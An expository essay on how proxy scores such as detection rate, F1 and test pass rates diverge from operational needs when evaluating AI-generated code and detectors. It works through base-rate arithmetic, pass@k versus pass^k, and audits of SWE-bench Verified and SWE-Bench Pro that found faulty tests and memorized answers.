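# Proxy metrics and operational requirements in evaluating AI-generated code and AI systems

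## Measured scores, requirements and the arithmetic of false alarms

People evaluate an AI system by running it on a set of cases and summarizing the results as a number. For code written by a language model, the number is usually the share of tests that the code passes. For a system that looks for threats or faults, it is the share of real ones that the system finds. Both numbers are easy to compute and make it easy to rank systems. The people who run these systems also need few false alarms, code without security holes that a colleague can still change next year, and no more checking than the staff can finish in a day. Researchers disagree about how evaluation should deal with the difference between what the scores measure and what these people need, and much of the disagreement depends on a simple calculation.

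### Two rules for flagging vulnerable code

In an invented example, a software company asks a coding agent (a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps) for a rule to flag code changes that introduce a security vulnerability. The company scores the rule only on the share of vulnerable changes it flags. Developers submit 10,000 changes a day, of which 10 are vulnerable. The agent produces two candidates. Rule A flags 99% of the vulnerable changes and 5% of the harmless ones. Rule B flags 80% of the vulnerable changes and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

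Rule A scores much higher than rule B on the company's measure. But it also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless changes, or about 500, so it raises roughly 510 alerts a day, of which about 10 (2%) are real. Rule B raises 18 alerts a day, of which 8 (about 44%) are real. Suppose the security staff can check 40 alerts a day and, with nothing else to go on, pick them at random. They would find 0.8 vulnerable changes a day on average under rule A, and 8 under rule B, because they could check every alert it raises.

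With A, the staff would find more than the 8 they find with B if they could check more than about 412 alerts a day, or if a second filter could rank the likeliest alerts first. A company with that capacity might reasonably pick A. The detection rate alone is not enough to calculate the break-even point.

The 5% false-positive rate chosen here is lower than the rates measured in recent tests. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on deciding whether single functions were vulnerable, and each wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless code. The paper argues for specialised security models, but the one it tested still wrongly flagged 9.7%.

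A *proxy metric* is a quantity that people measure because the thing they want is hard to measure directly. Lines of code are an old example. The 2026 essay *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* points out that a developer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones has improved the program but scores worse on this metric. In the invented company, the proxy is the share of vulnerable changes flagged. An *operational requirement* is what a system must do, and within what limits, to be worth using in its real setting. Here it is something like "find as many vulnerable changes as possible with 40 checks a day".

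The remaining terms are ratios calculated from four counts: real cases flagged (true positives, TP), real cases missed (false negatives, FN), harmless cases flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless cases left alone (true negatives, TN).

| Quantity | Formula | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall, or true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 99% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 0.1% |
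| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cases | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 2% | 44% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.04 | 0.57 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either one is low, which is why so many benchmarks report it as their single figure.

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score, and someone picks the threshold above which a case becomes an alert. That choice, called the *operating point*, sets both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both. Rules A and B could be one detector at two thresholds. A rule that flags every change has a perfect detection rate, so a detection rate is close to meaningless without its false positive rate.

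### How the base rate sets precision

The false positive rate and the precision sound alike, and people mix them up constantly. A 5% false positive rate does not mean that 5% of the alerts are false. In rule A's case 98% of them are. The link between the two is Bayes' rule, which here is only a matter of counting. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N cases, bN are real and the detector flags d × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless and the detector flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Precision is the first number of alerts over the sum of both, and N cancels:

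precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. Raising rule A's detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave its precision at about 2%, but halving its false positive rate would nearly double its precision.

The formula is easier to reason with in odds. The odds that an alert is real equal the odds that any case is real, multiplied by d / f. That ratio is about 20 for rule A and 800 for rule B. Both start from odds of 1 to 999, so the odds that an alert is real are roughly 1 to 50 for A and 4 to 5 for B. The detector with the higher d / f therefore has the better precision at any base rate, but whether that precision is good enough to work with depends on the base rate.

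In 2000, Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* brought this argument into computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick people that the 1% of healthy people who test positive account for nearly all the positive results. Most people guess a much higher chance. Ignoring the base rate when making such a guess is called the base-rate fallacy.

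Axelsson's main example is a small computer installation with a few dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. He supposed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about 10 records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, which still sounds excellent, the single security officer faces 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, and precision is about 2%. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise an attack.

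He then compared published results with the standard he had derived. All the anomaly detectors he looked at (systems that flag whatever is unusual) had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to the standard, though he questioned how well their results would carry over to real use.

Two of Axelsson's assumptions are less certain than the algebra, though neither uncertainty is enough to make a detector like rule A usable. The first is what counts as an event, because grouping the records differently would change both the base rate and the false positive rate. The invented company faces the same choice, since it could count changes, files or single lines. The second is how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in security and called for more research. He relied instead on studies of operators in settings such as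 power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the base-rate fallacy still affected the field two decades later because people working in it had no clear idea how low a false alarm rate has to be.

The same formula applies to detectors built on language models. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that check whether the references in a scientific paper are genuine. Conferences have begun to automate this check since fabricated citations started turning up in accepted papers. The false positive rates of 13 tools ranged from 4% to 70%. Assuming that 2% of citations in practice are fabricated, the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a precision of about 16%, or about five false accusations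 for every true one. Letting GPT-5.1 look references up in databases did not help much. Its detection rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 41% to 48%, so the ratio d / f hardly changed and precision at a 2% base rate stayed at about 4%. No database holds every paper, and the model tended to treat a single failed lookup as proof of fabrication. The paper attributes the result to this use of lookups, not to tool access in general.

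Results on real software are similar. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) ran vulnerability detectors on large real projects and sampled 6,442 of their reports. A high share of the model-based tools' reports were false. Traditional tools often issued many more warnings, and most of those were false too. Another AI system, Codex, sorted the reports into true and false, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

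### A test suite is a detector of bad code

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A whole suite of tests sorts programs into two piles, and so it is a detector as well, with a failed test as its alarm. It can go wrong in two directions. In a *false pass* the tests accept code that does not meet the requirement. In a *false rejection* they turn down code that does. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest programming problems, makes the idea explicit by treating each problem's suite as one classifier and measuring two rates:

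- the number of correct solutions that pass, over all correct solutions;
- the number of incorrect solutions that the suite rejects, over all incorrect solutions.

In this literature, a "positive" is a correct program, so a "false positive" is bad code that passed. This is the opposite of the usage in security, where a false positive is a false alarm. The terms "false pass" and "false rejection" avoid the confusion.

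False passes got attention first. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated their rate in CodeContests, its own collection of contest problems, and cut it from 62% to 4% by filtering problems and generating extra tests. The paper acknowledged that the tests for many problems still accepted programs that were correct but too slow. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported that 46% of the programs passing the CodeContests tests were correct in logic but too slow for the human-written tests. In APPS, an older collection, 60% of the programs that passed were wrong.

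The obvious remedy is more and harder tests, and the price of it shows up in the other error. *CodeContests+* (2025) generated new tests for the CodeContests problems and graded them on 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, later put several suites through one comparison on about 11 million submissions. Their results, restated as a detector's rates, are these:

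| Test suite | Incorrect code rejected | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, original | 81.5% | 14.8% |
| *CodeContests+*, about 25 tests per problem | 86.0% | 14.3% |
| *CodeContests+*, about 97 tests per problem | 89.4% | 16.2% |
| HardTests, by He and colleagues | 89.2% | 31.9% |
| CodeContests-O, by Cai and colleagues | 90.9% | 10.6% |

Roughly quadrupling the number of tests caught about three percentage points more of the bad code and rejected about two points more of the good code. HardTests caught no more bad code than the larger version of *CodeContests+* and rejected twice as much correct code. The last row suggests that this trade-off is avoidable, since better tests can catch more bad code while rejecting less good code. But Cai and colleagues refined their tests by running them against known right and wrong submissions and then graded the tests on the whole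 pool of such submissions, which probably makes that row's results look better than they should.

Bayes' rule applies here too, and people forget it even more readily. Suppose a test suite rejects 90% of bad programs and accepts 90% of good ones. If a model writes correct code 80% of the time, fewer than 3% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it writes correct code only 10% of the time, half of them are wrong. The share of passing code that is wrong therefore depends on both the suite and the model, so a figure measured for one model can't be applied to another.

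That may be part of why published figures differ so much. The figure for APPS is 60%, whereas *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference answer and found only 4 of them (1.85%) wrong. It attributes the low rate to the fact that debugging starts from a nearly correct program, which leaves less for a weak test suite to miss.

Real software projects are harder to test than contest problems because the requirement comes from a loosely worded description of a fault rather than a formal problem statement. SWE-bench, the best-known family of benchmarks of this kind, gives a model such a description and grades its patch with tests written by the project's developers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons why bad patches pass: the tests never run some of the code the patch affects, or they run it but check only surface behaviour. *SWE-ABS*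 strengthened the tests, and the new suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about a fifth. Some of the rejected patches may be correct. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), *SWE-ABS* first found that its new tests for 53 of 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and had to revise or remove those tests.

*SWE-ABS* also holds that passing the developers' tests is necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct. The claim that passing is necessary looks doubtful. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the same family, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some had tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while others failed working solutions because their tests required details the task never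 mentioned. Developers write tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible way of making it.

Measuring a test suite's two error rates also requires knowing which code is correct. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) grades tests on an unusually large pool of 82,579 candidate patches, 27,749 labeled "correct" and 54,830 labeled "incorrect". These labels come from running each benchmark's official tests, so if those tests are too strict or not thorough enough, some labels will be wrong.

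### How a correctly computed score misleads

The invented company's arithmetic was correct, and so was the 99% detection rate, but relying on that rate still led to the wrong rule for a staff of that size. A correct score can mislead in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

The company counted finds but not false alerts. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* describes the same habit in studies of programming tools under the heading "Measuring Only the Easy Half". The speed of producing code is easy to record, while review time, insecure code and later maintenance are not. The natural remedy is to add a second measurement and use it alongside the first. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 tasks built from real security flaws, each with a copy of the software from just before the fix and another from just after. An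 agent must name the files that contain the flaw in the first copy and name no files in the repaired one. Scoring only the flawed copies can favour systems that name many files, and scoring only the repaired copies can favour systems that rarely name any. An agent that uses up its allotted steps without answering gets full marks on a repaired copy.

The F1 score takes account of false alarms but doesn't show how common they are. Written in counts, it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so a miss and a false alarm lower it equally. Suppose there are 60 real cases. One detector finds all 60 and raises 30 false alarms, while another finds 40 and raises none. Both score 0.80, but few operators would consider them equally good, because a miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. The formula also leaves out the harmless cases that a detector correctly ignores. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for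 spotting employees who misuse their access, two models had the same F1 of 0.80 but false positive rates of 2.1% and 81.3%. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that F1 held steady across different ways of training vulnerability detectors while the false positive rate varied widely. Publishing the separate rates would reveal these differences and takes little effort.

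**The base rate in testing differs from the one in actual use.** Test sets often contain about as many real cases as harmless ones, because testing is slow and expensive when real cases are rare. On a half-and-half set, rule A has an F1 of 0.97 and rule B has 0.89. At the company's true base rate, A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.57, reversing the order. The same reversal happens with real systems. In the main *HALLMARK* set, where 54% of the citations are fabricated, DeepSeek-V3.2 has an F1 of 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 0.63. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also flags 70% of genuine citations. At a base rate of 2%, the F1 scores calculated from the published rates are 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.24 for Gemini.

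Anyone who has both rates can redo that sum for their own base rate, so a lopsided mix is fairly harmless once the rates are public. A difference in the *kind* of case is worse, because it changes the rates themselves. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine citations in their main set but 76% in a set of newer papers, most likely because those papers were not in its training data. Axelsson had raised the same worry about the largest trial of his day, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. The trial used simulated network traffic, and he said that how closely this resembled real traffic was a crucial question for any false alarm rate measured on it. Test suites have the same problem. When He and colleagues graded programs from one small language model, their HardTests suite did better than its rivals on both kinds of error. When Cai and colleagues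 compared suites on contest submissions from people, HardTests rejected nearly a third of the correct programs. No formula corrects for such a difference, so the only remedy is to test on cases from the setting where the system will be used.

There are four competing views on how to evaluate AI-generated code and AI systems. The first is that automatic test scores are the right yardstick and that better tests can fix their faults. The second is that evaluation should start from what each kind of error costs the operator. The third is that the people who use the work should judge it. The fourth, which goes back to Goodhart's law, is that no fixed measure stays reliable once someone optimises a system for it. These views differ on three questions that experiments can address: whether the detector with the best headline score is the one an operator would choose, whether code that passes its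 tests also meets the requirements they leave out, and what happens when the coding agent can see or write the tests.

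## The view that automatic test scores are the right yardstick and can be repaired

Running code against tests takes few resources and needs no reviewer, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste in programming. Anyone can run the same tests on another system and compare the two scores. People who think test scores are the right yardstick can accept that some tests are faulty, because they claim that engineers can find, count and fix faulty tests more easily than errors in a person's opinion. Researchers have been repairing coding benchmarks since at least 2023, so there is a record to check this claim against.

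### From comparing text to running code

Researchers used to grade generated code mainly by comparing its text with a reference answer. A common measure was BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. But two programs can do the same thing and share almost no lines, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than working ones. They proposed running the programs instead, partly because developers already judge each other's code that way. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because models train on public code, which contains the answers to many published problems.

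HumanEval had too few tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many and corrected errors in some of the benchmark's reference answers. Nearly every model's score dropped, by up to 19.3% when each model had one attempt per problem and by up to 28.9% when it had 100.

### What pass@k assumes

The score that HumanEval reports is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests. To estimate it, researchers run the model n times on a problem and count the c runs that pass. If they drew k of those n runs at random, the chance of drawing only failures would be C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. So

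pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all the problems. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents in settings such as customer service, introduced a stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model solves a problem in 8 of 10 runs. Only two runs failed, so any five of the ten must include a success, and pass@5 is 100%. There are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. Multiplying 0.8 by itself five times gives 33% instead. Both figures are estimates from the same ten runs, but only the counting formula is right on average over many such samples. Pass@5 suits a user who can try five times and pick the attempt that worked, while pass^5 suits one who needs five runs in a row to work, such as a company that lets an agent answer requests unsupervised.

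Picking the attempt that worked is often the hard part. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that already knows the tests. One of their models solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with a single attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the one of the 100 to which the model gave the highest average probability, as a user without tests might, it solved 44.5%.

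A high k also magnifies the effect of weak tests, because one false pass is enough to count a problem as solved. If each wrong program has a 2% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong programs passes is 87%. This is probably why the extra HumanEval tests lowered the 100-attempt scores most.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first scores 50% on every measure, while the second scores 40% with one attempt, 92% on pass@5 and 1% on pass^5.

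Real agents are in between. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. An agent using the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%, so in five runs per task it would succeed at least once and fail at least once on about 27% of the tasks. A weaker agent solved 34.4% on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

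Even if the tests are repeatable, an agent's score can change from run to run. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark with an unchanged agent, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the model's sampling randomness to zero did not remove the variation. Most papers report a single run, so a claimed gain of two or three points may be noise. Paying for more runs is an easy fix.

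### How SWE-bench grades a change

HumanEval's problems fit on a screen. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted tasks closer to a programmer's job, so they took them from GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Users there file "issues", which report faults or ask for features, and developers answer with "pull requests", which propose changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

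The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests. It writes a patch, the grader applies the patch to the code, and two sets of tests run:

- tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, which check whether the patch solves the problem;
- tests that passed both before and after, which check whether the patch breaks anything else.

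The task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, and the score is the share of tasks resolved. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

Jimenez and colleagues listed "robust evaluation" among the benchmark's strengths, along with the freedom to solve an issue differently from the original developers. The grading supports neither claim very well. The median task has 51 tests that check whether old behaviour still works, but only 40% of tasks have more than one test of the fix. Tests written for one fix can also reject a different valid fix.

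OpenAI tried to remove the bad tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of new models routinely reported scores on it for the next year and a half.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

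In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not give. One task was to make pylint, a developers' tool, read Python's type annotations. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library sympy had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

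The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the full benchmark. Choosing tasks this way is a good method for finding tests that reject correct code, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong code, since models usually pass those tasks.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework involved. An overly strict test therefore lowers scores unequally, because a model that has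 memorized the original fix can pass it while an equally skilled model that has not will fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised others to use SWE-Bench Pro. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" and, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, runs the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own machines.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

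Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* with these weaknesses in mind. They took public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and bought private code from startups. The reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. To prevent false rejections, people rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements, along with any function names the tests use.

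GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. That is probably part of the reason, but a list of requirements also specifies what to build, so some of the gain may have come from easier tasks rather than fairer grading.

OpenAI's July 2026 estimate that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken rests on two reviews. Both covered the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. The result was 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task, and their judgements gave a total of 249, or 34.1%. With the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, less than five months after making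 it.

The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may not be progress. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% at a medium reasoning setting, with a limit of $2 per task. At the high setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits, but 41.8% in the paper's main results, which apparently did not use the $2 limit. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety tries to avoid such differences on its public dashboard by testing all models in the same setup, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

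A model can pass a broken task, which is how it can score 80.3% on a benchmark in which 30% of the tasks are broken. Some broken tasks have weak tests, and in others a model may guess or remember what the tests require. At 80.3%, the model passed 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, at least 56 of those passes came from broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 105 by the engineers' count.

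### False rejections, false passes and the score

OpenAI sorted the SWE-Bench Pro faults into four types, three of which mainly cause false rejections. Overly strict tests require one particular implementation. Underspecified prompts omit something the hidden tests require. Misleading prompts steer the agent toward a wrong solution. The Decoder reported an example from the Open Library project, in which the description specified one space but the test required two.

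The other type, low-coverage tests, causes false passes by checking too little of the requested feature. The two reviews' results differed most on this type. The agents assigned 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks to it, while the engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the initial filter had passed, so both figures are more likely too low than too high.

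False rejections lower a score and false passes raise it, but the size of each effect depends on how good the agent is. Let q be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong patches that they accept. Then

score = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × a

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches (r) and accept 15% of incorrect ones (a). An agent that actually solves 10% of the tasks scores 22.5%, and one that solves 95% scores 86%. At 60% the errors cancel and the score is correct, although 12% of the individual verdicts are wrong. Faulty tests therefore raise the scores of weak agents, lower those of strong ones and make the difference between them look smaller. This also helps explain why overly strict tests became a prominent complaint only in 2026. When the best model solved 2% of the tasks, there were few correct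 patches to reject, and a task with an unfair test looked much like a hard one.

The available evidence suggests that faulty tests distort rankings as well as scores. This weakens the defence that the exact score matters less than the ranking, which should survive if the faults affect all submissions alike. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) notes that when *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, all 30 leading submissions changed rank. Leading submissions often have similar scores, so small changes can reorder many of them. But when Aggarwal and Hu loosened the overly strict tests, the gains ranged from 33 to 60 tasks, a difference of more than five percentage points on a 500-task benchmark.

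### How far repair has got

Aggarwal and Hu tried to find overly strict tests without paying engineers to read them. Two language models from different companies read the task description and the tests, but not the original fix. Each estimates whether every reasonable correct solution would pass, and the method flags a task only if both models rate this as unlikely. Among tasks that human reviewers had already labelled, it flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. The true rate of false alarms may be higher than 4%, because the sound tasks were ones that at least 90% of the top submissions had solved. Across whole benchmarks, the method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

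They then had a model loosen the flagged SWE-bench Verified tests. When they regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed. As a check, they forced the model to loosen the tests for unflagged tasks too, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. Loosening tests evidently lets some patches pass whether or not the tests were fair, so their calculated gain of up to 12 percentage points for the top submissions is best read as an upper limit.

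*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents, and requires stronger proof that a test is too strict. A model must write a reasonable alternative fix and run the tests to show that they reject it, rather than just give its opinion. The usual repair is to add the missing requirement to the description without giving away the solution. Fixing faults was much harder than finding them, and only 184 of 588 repair attempts passed the final checks.

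The largest repair so far comes from Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours ruling on 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, about two hours per task. When they rewrote a description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve the task from the new text alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

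There are now several estimates of how much of SWE-Bench Pro was faulty:

| Check | What it counted | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two language models | Overly strict tests | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest*, a language model | Tests scoring below 80 out of 100 for quality | 37% |
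| Dan and colleagues, audits and engineers | Tasks repaired or discarded | 66% |

The last figure is high mainly because it includes 247 tasks with defects in the grading scripts or the computing environment. Without those and a few miscellaneous edits, 212 tasks remain, or 29%. The checks don't use exactly the same categories, but most of their estimates are close to a third. Such a high rate isn't inevitable. The audit in *SWEPatchTest* also covered DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and kept 110 of its 113 tasks.

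The evidence partly supports the defenders' claim. Engineers and models found the faults, several teams roughly agreed on how many there were, and the work is getting cheaper. But people had screened SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for these same faults before release, and later audits still found many. Dan and colleagues observe that better agents run into defects in the tasks that earlier agents never reached. A benchmark can therefore look sound while its scores are low, and by the time the faults appear, developers have already used it to choose models.

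The repaired benchmark leaves little room to measure further improvement in the best systems. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the V2 tasks, failing about four, and Claude Fable 5.1 resolves 99.1%. This difference of two tasks is far too small to rank them. The scores still clearly separate weaker systems, the lowest of which resolves 87.2%.

The method of repair also changes what the score measures. If a test checks something the description leaves out, engineers can loosen the test or add to the description. Dan and colleagues added to the description because they had ruled out changing a hidden test to fit the description. This makes the grading fairer, but the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent can work out what a vague request means, which is a large part of a programmer's job. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* instead keeps the instructions short and has an AI agent write tests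 adapted to each submitted solution. This should make correct alternatives more likely to pass, but the tests differ between submissions, and the agent that writes them can make mistakes.

Companies can also build a benchmark from their own work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, describes 65 tasks made from changes that the company's engineers had already reviewed and accepted, graded with the tests that came with those changes. Each task had to pass 11 automatic checks and an adversarial review. With a small model, a trial cost as little as $0.24, or about $47 for three trials of every task. Snowflake's own agent did best, solving 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three trials. This pass@3 score assumes that someone can tell which of the three attempts worked.

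Weak tests have proved harder to repair than strict ones. Dan and colleagues found 34 tasks whose main fault was insufficient testing. In one, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a version that never stored anything would have passed. The engineers added a single check to one of these tasks and discarded the other 33, because writing new tests was not part of their job. Discarding such a task prevents false passes, but it also removes from the benchmark a feature that nobody had tested properly. Work that developers don't usually test never entered SWE-bench at all, because every task began as a change for which a developer had written a test. Deng and colleagues left security, readability and ease of maintenance for future work, and a maintainer could still refuse a patch that passes every test in the repaired benchmark.

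## The view that evaluation should start from the cost of each kind of error

Repairing a benchmark makes its results more accurate, but two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. A code reviewer that misses a security hole and one that complains about a harmless line have each made one error, but few companies would pay as much to avoid the second as the first. People who hold the second view therefore think a score means little until someone has said which decision it will inform and how much harm each kind of error does.

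GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends that when a system built on a language model performs poorly, engineers first define the decision they have to make, choose the metric to base it on and work out which mistakes they can accept. Engineers tend to start by rewriting the prompt or switching models.

Evaluators have to turn those choices into numbers before they can test a system against them. One way is to assign a weight to each kind of error and add up the weighted errors. The other is to set a limit on one error rate and reduce the other as far as that limit allows.

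### Putting a price on each error

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the automatic code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer reads a proposed change, can search the rest of the project and run code, and leaves comments on possible bugs. Trębacz and colleagues want the expected benefit of each comment to exceed its expected cost, which they express as

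P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

The saving is what the developer gains from hearing about a real bug now instead of later. The checking cost is the work of reading the comment and looking at the code, which someone has to do whether the comment is right or wrong. The false-alarm cost is any further damage from a wrong comment, such as an unnecessary edit or the developer taking the next comment less seriously.

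The formula implies a minimum precision. Let p be the probability that a comment is correct, S the saving, V the checking cost and F the false-alarm cost. The comment is worth showing if

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

Collecting the terms with p gives p(S + F) > V + F, so

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a comment takes one team 10 minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 20, and catching a real bug early saves 60. The lowest acceptable precision is then 30/80, or 37.5%. For a second team that saves 600 minutes by catching the bug, it is 30/620, or about 5%. A reviewer that is right once in ten comments would lose the first team 22 minutes per comment and save the second team 32. The right operating point therefore depends on where the reviewer is used, even if the reviewer and the code are identical.

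If checking a comment takes as much time as the comment saves, the minimum reaches 100% and no comment is worth showing. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, which would be correct but a waste of time.

The 37.5% minimum applies to each comment, and a reviewer can exceed it on average while still leaving comments that fall below it. Imagine a reviewer that leaves ten comments with a 90% chance of being right and ten with a 20% chance. Its average precision is 55%, but while the first ten comments gain the team 420 minutes in total, the other ten lose it 140. The team would do better with a reviewer that left only the first ten.

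The condition can also be written in odds, which makes it easy to combine with the base rate. The odds that an alert is real must exceed (V + F) / (S − V). In the invented company, where one change in a thousand is vulnerable, a saving of 60 minutes requires the ratio of detection rate to false positive rate to be above about 600. Rule B meets this requirement with a ratio of 800, but rule A has a ratio of only 20. Even at a saving of 600 minutes, the required ratio is about 51, so rule A still fails.

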